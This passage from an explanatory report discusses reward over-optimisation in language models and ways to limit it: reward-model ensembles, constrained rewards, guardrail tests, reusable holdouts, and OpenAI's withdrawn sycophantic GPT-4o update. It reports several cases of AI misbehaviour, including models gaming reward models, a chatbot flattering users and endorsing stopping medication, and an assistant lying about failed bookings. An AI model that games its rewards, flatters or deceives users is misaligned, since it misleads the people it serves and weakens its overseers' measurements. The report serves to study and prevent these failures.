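The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the aim. However, a developer who underestimates the angle θ may get no protection. Experts could judge a sample of the model's behaviour to help estimate the angle, though in a live product the angle may change as the users change. The distances are also hard to calculate. The simulated worlds had at most a few hundred situations, far fewer than a language model meets, and approximating the distances from samples would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Developers of language models can't yet apply the rule directly, but they can watch for its warning sign, which is a metric that rises more and more slowly as the model moves away from its starting point.

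### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will score badly with the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores, which can lead to different choices:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
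| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The mean scores the exploit higher, while the other two methods score the sound answer higher. When the team picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither of those two methods led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For a small reward model, the ensembles improved final quality over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when a quarter were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods still needed a KL penalty, but a β of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a β 20 times as large.

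These conditions suited ensembles because the wrong labels were random, and random errors partly cancel out. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and built reward models on each. In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the original model's summaries. It rated the pick higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five built on the same language model, and 90% with five built on different ones. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. In reinforcement learning, using a separate language model as the judge revealed more reward hacking than using the larger reward model did.

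Some hacks earned high scores from every member of the ensemble. When the team trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers.

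A short calculation explains why adding more models doesn't solve this. If each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of k models has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five models reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring the variance below 50%.

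Reward models trained on live reactions can share the same errors even when each model predicts those reactions well. Meta's users gave more hearts to messages that contained "bye", so five reward models trained on those hearts would probably all have learned to reward farewells.

Ensembles also take more compute, since every answer needs several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the reward models share most of their network or developers average the models' parameters into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that in all the lower-compute ensembles they knew of, the reward models start from the same pretrained model, which gives up the kind of variety that helped most in their tests.

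### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect preferences between the current model's answers and train a new reward model on those preferences, so that the reward model learns to judge the kinds of answers the current model gives.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining the reward model. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. In the first round, the gold model's score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every design they tested.

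Reward models trained on the preferences from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest round, or on a sample of the same size drawn from every round. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was not significantly better than using the newest one, although ensembles did much better with larger reward models.

Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model, because a model that had over-optimised early was hard to repair. When training continued from one round to the next, the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Continuing was the least successful choice here, although the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts large gains from fresh feedback if the distances covered in successive rounds add up.

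This is a warning for live loops that keep adjusting the deployed model, but the experiment didn't test such loops directly. It used a language model with only 410 million parameters and pushed it hard, with a KL penalty of 0.0001. A company that makes small updates and checks each one may catch the damage earlier. It could also periodically retrain an older version on all the reactions collected since. Neither precaution helps if the reactions favour the wrong answers, and an experiment with a gold model can't test for that.

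### Weights and limits

In a weighted sum of rewards, such as Meta used, a large gain on one measure can make up for a large loss on another. Relative to the baseline, Han and colleagues report 28% more hearts and 16% less helpfulness for their aggressive version, and 9.7% more hearts and 4% less helpfulness for their moderate one. If a company chose between the finished versions by giving hearts a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w, their scores would be

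aggressive: 28w − 16(1 − w)

moderate: 9.7w − 4(1 − w).

The aggressive version wins when w is above about 40%, the moderate version wins between about 29% and 40%, and the baseline wins below that. Suppose the company instead asks for as many hearts as possible, provided that helpfulness falls by no more than 5%. It would then choose the moderate version however much it values hearts, because the aggressive version exceeds that limit.

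The sum is only illustrative, because the two percentages are on different scales. If each percentage point of helpfulness counted double, the aggressive version would need a weight above 57% to win. A floor also needs a meaningful scale. For example, the company could require that annotators prefer the old version's answers no more than 53% of the time. Estimates from Meta's helpfulness scores put that figure at about 52% for the moderate version, which would pass, and about 56% for the aggressive one, which would fail.

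Lambert sees a similar problem in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the main rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve.

Developers can build limits into training by letting the weights change. Training then maximises

main reward + Σ μᵢ × (scoreᵢ − limitᵢ),

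where i stands for each of the other rewards. If a score is below its limit, the algorithm raises its weight, μᵢ, and once the score is above the limit, the algorithm lowers the weight again.

Moskovitz and colleagues used this method to bring each reward to a chosen value without exceeding it. They called this value the proxy point, beyond which raising the reward makes the model worse. In their most successful version, the weights could turn negative, which pushed a reward back down if it went too high. The main reward was for staying close to the original model.

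They tested the method by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely its wording matched the human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. To approximate the real aim, they used an average of other text-quality measures instead of human judgments. The best two constrained methods beat training with fixed weights, even though the team used as many trial runs to tune the weights as to find the limits. The constrained model also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long.

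Choosing the limits was the difficult part. Setting them 10% too low limited quality, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. The best limits for the two rewards together also differed from those for each reward alone, so a developer can't set them one at a time. Finding them requires at least some access to the true measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and also relied on a gold model to find the proxy point.

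Another weakness is that the mathematics guarantees good behaviour only for the average over training, not for the final model a company would release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for training with a minimum threshold on each objective.

A floor also leaves room for losses down to the minimum, because the model isn't rewarded for staying well above it. It protects only what the developer measures. For example, Meta's moderate version would pass the 5% floor on helpfulness despite its extra goodbyes.

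### Guardrails and small losses that add up

Guardrail metrics apply the same idea when a company decides whether to ship an update. A common mistake is to accept an update because the test found no significant drop, since a small test may miss a large one. A non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. The update passes only if the data rule out a loss bigger than an agreed margin:

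measured change − 1.96 × standard error > −margin.

Suppose users complete 80% of their tasks, the margin for acceptable loss is one percentage point, and a new version measures 0.3 points worse. With 2,000 tasks per version, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.2. The drop isn't significant, but the update fails because the real loss could be well over one point. With 50,000 tasks per version, the interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.2, so the update passes.

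Guardrails can also block good updates. If each of ten independent guardrails would pass a harmless update 90% of the time, the update has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Larger tests reduce this problem, as does limiting guardrails to measures that matter.

In a feedback loop, the margin creates a further problem because the company grants it again with every update. If 20 updates each lose 0.5%, what remains is

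0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905,

a total loss of about 9.5%. Every update could pass a 1% margin along the way. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, this could happen in about four days.

The remedy is to compare each update with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. If the company allows a total loss of 2% from the older version, the first four updates in this example pass and the fifth fails. The total loss also becomes easier to detect as it grows. If users complete 80% of tasks, detecting a single 0.5% loss takes about 160,000 tasks per version by the usual rule for A/B tests, but detecting the combined loss after 20 updates takes fewer than 500.

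Both versions have to serve the same current mix of users, as in any A/B test. The company also has to avoid changing the reference version too often. If it allowed a 2% loss and chose a new reference version every month, it could lose about 21.5% in a year without breaking its own rule.

### Which remedy answers which failure

These remedies work best against extremal failure, in which training pushes a useful proxy too far. They cannot fix a metric that has no causal effect on the aim, and they offer little protection against a model that learns to win approval by deceiving its users.

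| Remedy | Failure it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift towards answers that the reward model can't judge | Bad habits that take only a small change; harm to a small group of users |
| Early stopping | Training past the point where quality peaks | Lost improvement; a stopping point based on a poor estimate of the aim |
| Several reward models | Exploits of one reward model's own errors | Errors that all the reward models share |
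| Retrained reward model | Errors on the current model's new kinds of answer | Biased ratings; damage left over from earlier rounds |
| Limits on each reward | A gain on one measure paying for a serious loss on another | Badly chosen limits; losses that no reward measures |
| Guardrails against the last version and a fixed older one | Sudden losses and small ones that add up | Losses that no guardrail measures; a reference version that keeps moving |

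## Keeping a measure that training does not touch

Guardrails, early stopping and limits on rewards all rely on some measure of quality that stays accurate while training raises the metric. Training on a measure or repeatedly choosing models by it makes it less accurate. A developer who runs a feedback loop therefore needs at least one measure outside the loop.

Developers can keep some data, such as certain questions or users, out of training. Testing on that data shows whether a gain carries over to new cases, but not whether the gain is worth having. For instance, a test on held-out heart reactions would have counted the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot as an improvement. To detect them, developers would need a different kind of measure, such as a word count or a person reading the conversations.

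Any holdout becomes less reliable if its results guide decisions, even if no question leaks into the training data. Suppose a team tests 20 updates on 1,000 hidden questions, and each update would get 80% right in the long run. The highest score will on average be about 2.4 points too high, because of the same luck that helps a company that tests many variants on Arena. If the team builds the next update on the winner, it is relying partly on that luck.

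### How a hidden test wears out

A test can compare a great many models safely if the developer fixes them all before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, start from a standard result. With k such models and n items, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured score is within

√( ln(40k) / (2n) )

of the model's true score. With 1,000 items, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.0 points for 400 models and 8.5 points for 40,000. The error grows only as the square root of (log k)/n.

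When each model depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as the square root of k/n, which is much faster. Blum and Hardt prove this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Take a test of 1,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit 400 sheets of random answers and note each score. A sheet gets about half the questions right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
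2. Flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%. The sheets now average about 51.3%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the sheets give.

On a typical question, about 205 of the 400 sheets now have the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 10. The majority answer is therefore right about 69% of the time, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

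| Random sheets | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 55% | 84% |

The best single sheet is merely lucky, while the vote combines a little luck from every sheet. Holding the vote of 400 sheets to 55% would take a test of about 16,000 questions. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent the attack, because it works as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, or about three points here. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets and would reach about 64%.)

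In practice, a team might try 400 small changes that have no real effect, keep the ones that happened to raise the hidden score, and combine them. Changes to a model don't add up as neatly as votes, so the example with random answers is a worst case. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies, including the one by Roelofs and colleagues, found far less damage from years of reuse. One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers learn very little about the individual items if they use a test only to see whether their latest model is well above the previous best.

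A live loop may lack that restraint, because software can act on differences that a researcher would ignore. It also uses its tests much more often. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's runs about 1,750 times a year, so if every cycle used the same 1,000 items, k would exceed n within seven months.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence makes that restraint a rule. The organiser of a competition keeps the answers and picks a step size, say three points. For each submission, the Ladder then does the following:

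1. Compute the new model's score on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best score reported so far by more than the step, report it, rounded to a multiple of the step. This becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

A step of three points allows at most about 34 new scores between 0% and 100%, however many models people submit. The 400 random sheets would usually produce only two or three of them, far too few for a useful vote.

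The guarantee is that the reported best score stays close to the true score of the best model so far, with an error that scales roughly as the cube root of (log kn)/n. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can improve on an error rate of the square root of (log k)/n. Taken literally, their formula requires more than 200,000 items to keep the total error below six points with 95% probability, given a step of three points and 400 submissions.

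In trials the Ladder did well with far fewer items. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its step size from the standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. On 4,000 yes/no items, the final score was no further off than the luckiest of the random answer sheets would be, while Kaggle's ordinary scoring became strongly biased. They also rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and those differences were within the range of chance. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate.

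The protection depends on each participant having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Teams within a company could cause a similar problem by sharing their results on the same test.

The Ladder reports only improvements, which is a more serious drawback for live loops. If a model's score falls from 80% to 60%, the Ladder still reports 80%, so it is better suited to a contest for the best model than to use as a guardrail. Many small real gains, such as Cursor's 2.28% rise in edits kept, would also go unreported until they added up to a full step.

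### The reusable holdout

The method of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, does raise an alarm when something is wrong. It assumes that the developer can compute the same measure on training data and on a holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for disagreements, such as ten. Each time the developer asks about a measure, it does the following:

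1. Compute the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added to it, report the training average.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout average with noise added, and take one from the budget.
4. Stop answering once the budget is spent.

Suppose a model gets 82% on the training data. If it gets 80% on the holdout, the developer sees 82% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If it gets 71% on the holdout, the developer sees a figure near 71%, with some noise added, and nine of the allowed disagreements remain. The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single item, so the developer can't tune the model to individual items.

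In theory, the number of questions the holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided that the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on bad hypotheses as the method's main limit. The constants are also so large that, for 1,000 questions, ten disagreements and an error below five points with 95% probability, the formula in the proof requires about 70 million items.

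Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no method could be expected to predict more than 50% of new labels. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that best matched the labels on both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was over 63% with an ordinary holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. When the team made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't hide real patterns.

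The team behind Meta's AI characters already makes a similar comparison between results on user prompts and results on internal testers' prompts. But nothing limits how often engineers can check the gap between the two and adjust the model until it closes.

### When a test has many scores

The Ladder was designed for a single ranking. Developers of language models usually look at several scores at once, such as coding, safety and cost, and a model can be the best on one combination of them but not another. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the Ladder's protection considerably.

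If users can weight the scores however they like, many more submissions can count as a new best, and each new best reveals something about the hidden items. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of hidden items needed for k submissions grows with log k, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although unknown constants multiply both.

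Allouah and Duchi also tested an attack on saved results from four language model benchmarks. They picked two models that were good at different things and built thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. In one arrangement, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. A final router then followed the majority choice of the promising routers, as in the example with 400 answer sheets.

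The final router never came first on the held-out questions. On the reused questions, it came first in an average of 95.2% of trials across the four benchmarks when scores for every task were revealed, and in 48.5% when only overall records were. With overall records, the rate varied widely by benchmark and was 0.8% on one and 76% on another. Requiring a clear improvement before revealing anything lowered the rates. With a margin of half a point, they were 66.8% for task scores and 8.4% for overall records on one benchmark.

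These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They propose a "Frontier Ladder" that reveals a model's scores, with noise, only if the model is clearly better under some permitted weighting. A company can get part of the benefit more simply by fixing the weights in advance. It might also tell its engineers only whether an update passed, and not the ten separate guardrail results.

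### Whether anyone uses these methods for language models

No language model developer appears to have published an account of using either algorithm to protect its own tests. Blum and Hardt wrote that use in a live competition had still to be tried. The closest trial so far is in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), where agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus took the role of the researchers and developed models for eight tasks, including classifying images and training a reward model on human preferences.

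In one condition the agents saw their exact score on a hidden validation set after every attempt. In the other, a one-bit version of the Ladder, they learned only whether the latest model had beaten the best so far. The agents with one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on a further holdout in all eight tasks. But there was little overfitting for the restriction to prevent, because the agents that saw exact scores didn't overfit noticeably either.

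The one-bit version also gives much more usable guarantees. An agent that makes at most 50 attempts and stops at its seventh improvement can receive only about 14 million different sequences of answers by that last improvement. With 5,000 items, this limit guarantees that the final score is within 4.7 points of its true value. For the five classification tasks, a sharper calculation reduced the margin to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

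Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The team then tested a way to detect overfitting that any developer could use. One agent summarised the method in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. A summary that short can usually describe a real improvement but not hundreds of memorised answers. The fresh agent fell clearly short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only six of the other 64.

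This check can't catch a bad habit that generalises. For example, a fresh team could easily reproduce Meta's extra hearts from a description as short as "Be cheerful and say goodbye often".

### Private questions and sealed sets

Most developers rely on simpler protections, starting with private questions. A set held by the developer is convenient, but the people who want a good result also decide when to use it. If an outside body holds the set, it can limit the number of attempts and report only a pass or a fail. Testing a model that runs on the developer's servers still sends the questions there, so the two sides have to agree that nobody will store or train on them. Outsiders can't check for broken questions until the holder retires and publishes the set.

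Rotating the questions limits how long an error can last. A company with 12,000 items could use a new set of 1,000 each month. Scores would be less precise, with the standard error for a model that gets 80% right rising from 0.4 points on the full set to 1.3. Rotation doesn't make each set harder to game. If an attacker spread 400 random answer sheets over four sets of 250 questions, the majority vote would still reach 69% on every set. But a method tuned to one set would fall back to 50% on the next, which would expose the false gain.

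Important conclusions are safer when they rest on items that have never guided a decision. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) advises ranking contestants only on examples for which the system has never reported an accuracy. Kaggle's final rankings work this way. In the photo contest, 3,600 items determined the public scores and the other 8,400 determined the winners.

A developer can do the same with a sealed set that it opens perhaps twice a year to check whether the working test is still accurate. Suppose it splits one pool of questions at random, and a model scores 84% on the 1,000 working items but 78% on the 1,000 sealed ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of under two points, so the working score is very probably inflated. The developer should record the difference and replace the working set. If it chooses updates that narrow the difference, the sealed set becomes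 another working set.

The users in a long-running control group are a holdout too, and the same rule applies to them.

### Experts who read random conversations

Questions with known answers can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but an expert who reads whole conversations may notice it. The conversations have to be chosen at random, because a sample drawn from complaints and low ratings would leave out users who were pleased with bad advice. The readers shouldn't see the ratings or know which version of the model produced a conversation, and they shouldn't be the people whose judgements train the reward model. Expert testers distrusted the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, although other measures favoured it.

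Experts who read a random sample of conversations can find common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If they read 300 conversations and find no example of a fault, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Experts would need to read about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, which would take more than 300 hours at five minutes each. Once people have described a rare fault, a grading model can search for it while the experts look for new ones.

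Persuasive wrong answers can also fool experts, as they fooled the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment. An expert who checks a medical summary needs a record of the original consultation and enough time to compare the two. Otherwise, the expert will reward whatever sounds convincing.

A model's written reasoning can serve as another independent measure if training does not target it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show automated graders the model's reasoning during training.

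Outside evaluators add another kind of independence because their pay and promotion don't depend on the metric. But they still depend on the developer for access, and may have to let the developer review their findings before publishing them, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a live loop, the model also keeps changing during the evaluation, so outsiders would need either repeated access to the deployed version or a frozen copy that the developer compares with each new version.

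### Fixing what the holdout finds

A holdout is only useful if the developer acts on what it shows, but doing so means the holdout is no longer independent of training. If expert readers discover that an assistant lies about failed bookings, the company can't leave the fault in place to preserve the holdout. But once engineers change the training until the readers stop objecting, the readers' approval has become a target. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk customers out of travelling. A retest that counted only false confirmations would have recorded this as a success.

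How much a fix reduces the holdout's reliability depends on what the engineers learn from the results. Suppose a company runs 100 pass-or-fail checks on the same 1,000 items and retires the set after the third failure. There are only 166,751 possible sequences of results. Using that number as k in the formula for models fixed in advance gives a margin of 8.9 points for the final model, compared with 4.3 for a single test. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, based on this principle. It can answer any yes/no question about the holdout, including whether experts found more than five serious faults in it.

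Giving engineers the failed items makes a test much less reliable, because they can then correct exactly those cases. For example, a model might fail 8% of the items in each of two random sets of 1,000, and engineers might see only the failures from the first set. After their fix, the model fails 1% of the first set and 5% of the second. The second set gives the more reliable estimate, which is that the fix removed about three-eighths of the problem. Using the first set would put the reduction at seven-eighths.

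When a hidden test reveals a fault, developers can describe it to engineers, for example as "claims success after a tool has failed", and have them collect their own examples from live traffic. The original test items stay hidden for one retest, which should also check whether another fault has replaced the first, such as discouraging the customer from booking. The company then moves those items to the working test, where they can still catch a return of the old fault, and has experts prepare new hidden items.

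An independent measure is therefore a recurring expense that grows with the number of faults it finds. A company that updates its model every few hours but pays for new expert material only once a year will either spend most of that year relying on a holdout weakened by repeated use or be reluctant to use it. The company can instead decide how many fresh checks it can afford and limit its updates between them accordingly.

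## Deciding on a release when the measures disagree

An independent measure is of little use if the company can ignore it when deciding on a release. A developer may have good test scores and a successful A/B test while a few experts are uneasy about the model, and somebody has to decide which of these counts. OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update and withdrew it within days. Both the company and some of its employees have since described the decision.

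### What each step of a release can stop

Developers usually test a model without customers before releasing it to all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes offline tests, hands-on use by in-house experts, safety tests and then an A/B test on a small number of users. The company then rolls out the model, monitors it and restores the previous version if something goes wrong.

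| Step | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Lost skills and known safety faults | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Use by experts | Odd behaviour that has no test yet | Rare faults and slow effects on users |
| A/B test | Versions that users like or use less | Faults that users enjoy; rare harms |
| Staged rollout | Common faults, before they reach everyone | Faults that take longer to appear than a stage lasts |
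| Monitoring | Continued exposure, if someone acts on it | Whatever the company doesn't look for |
| Rollback | Further harm from the new version | Harm already done; faults in the old version |

Only the offline tests and the experts can catch a fault before it reaches customers. At OpenAI in early 2025, safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress. It called the experts' sessions "vibe checks" and had no formal rule that a personality fault could stop a launch.

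A staged rollout helps only if the stages are long enough for problems to be noticed. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday, but didn't recognise the problem until Sunday. Holding the update at 1% of its 500 million weekly users over the weekend would have limited it to roughly five million people. Someone would still have had to notice the fault, and nobody had noticed it from the A/B test results.

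Monitoring also depends on what people look for. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

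OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. This update changed how the model used feedback and memory, added fresher data, and introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers made many candidate versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. The winner was known internally as HH. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off because it tried too hard to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

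OpenAI confirms that the offline tests looked good, the A/B test suggested that users liked the model, and some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the process either. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval, launched the model, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

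Complaints began at once. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a policy brief by former US government technologists, lists more serious reports, including one that the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

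### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's posts are the company's official account of its own mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, so readers need to check which kind of source each claim comes from.

| Point | What OpenAI states | What the *Times* reporters add |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small group of users seemed to like the model | Users were also likelier to come back daily (four employees) |
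| Expert testers | Some felt that it was slightly off; hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy (three employees) |
| Cause | Several changes combined, including the thumbs reward | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked (no source given) |
| Restored version | More balanced than the one withdrawn | Also sycophantic, by chief executive Sam Altman's own public description |

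The disagreement over the testers matters most because, if staff had already named the problem as sycophancy, OpenAI overrode a specific warning rather than a vague feeling. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI says staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the Slack discussion may not have counted as a result of the formal testing. Outsiders can't settle this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law's brief still listed as open questions who had authorised the release and what score the model had needed. It also said that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

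### The version that stayed in use

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". That version was GG, released in late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

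GG may well have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering. If so, rolling back to GG would not have reduced the flattery to an acceptable level, and testing HH against GG would have measured only the increase between those two versions. To measure the whole change, testers would also have needed a version from before GG.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show why the company couldn't treat excessive flattery as merely annoying, though they can't establish how many crises the chatbot caused or which version was responsible.

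OpenAI had already had another warning from a study with researchers at MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the suggestion lapsed for months. According to three employees they cite, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Doubts about causation were reasonable, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. But a reminder to take a break requires little work and is easy to remove, so it needed much less proof than a change that was harder to make or undo.

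In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company watches whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is useful.

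The target gives the people who approve releases a reason to prefer whichever version brings users back, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained any model to increase use. By the employees' account, HH had done best at bringing users back. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but if it judges satisfaction by return visits, a model like HH could win again.

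### Evidence against both sides

Critics of live metrics and critics of static benchmarks can both cite this case, because HH did well on both kinds of measure. The fixed tests missed the flattery because none of them covered it. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and a similar one would probably have detected flattery this crude. The case is therefore an argument for writing the missing test rather than relying on whatever fixed tests a company already has.

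The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, as intended. Experiments have since confirmed that people rate sycophantic answers highly. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and among the results of the A/B test. The model's success in the test therefore partly repeated its success in training, and because both results shared an error, the second added little evidence to the first.

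Human judgement did better, but it's easy to overstate how much better. Some testers worried mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine. Public use then exposed HH within two days, because its flattery was so ridiculous that people complained. The public had already been using GG for about a month without forcing OpenAI to withdraw it.

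### How much an objection should count

The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it is if the model has a particular fault than if it doesn't. A good A/B test result can therefore count against an update, if sycophantic updates are more likely than sound ones to produce it. Objections from expert testers can be weighed in the same way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 updates are sycophantic and 950 are sound, and that testers object to 80% of the sycophantic ones and 20% of the sound ones. They would object correctly to 40 updates and mistakenly to 190, so an update they object to would have about a 17% chance of being sycophantic.

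If 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests, because users enjoy flattery, but only 60% of sound ones do, then 36 sycophantic and 114 sound updates win among those the testers dislike. This assumes that the testers' reaction and the A/B result are otherwise unrelated. Winning the A/B test therefore raises the chance that a disliked update is sycophantic to 24%, so a manager who treated the win as a reason to dismiss the testers' concerns would be drawing the wrong conclusion.

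Blocking the release is right if

p × loss from releasing a faulty update > (1 − p) × loss from delaying a sound one,

where p is the chance of a fault. At 24%, that means blocking whenever a faulty release would cost more than about three times as much as a delay. For a product with hundreds of millions of users and a delay of a week, it very likely would.

By the same arithmetic, a sycophancy test could overturn the block. If the test passes 90% of sound updates and only 10% of sycophantic ones, an update that passes has about a 3% chance of being sycophantic, even though the testers objected.

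### A rule for conflicts

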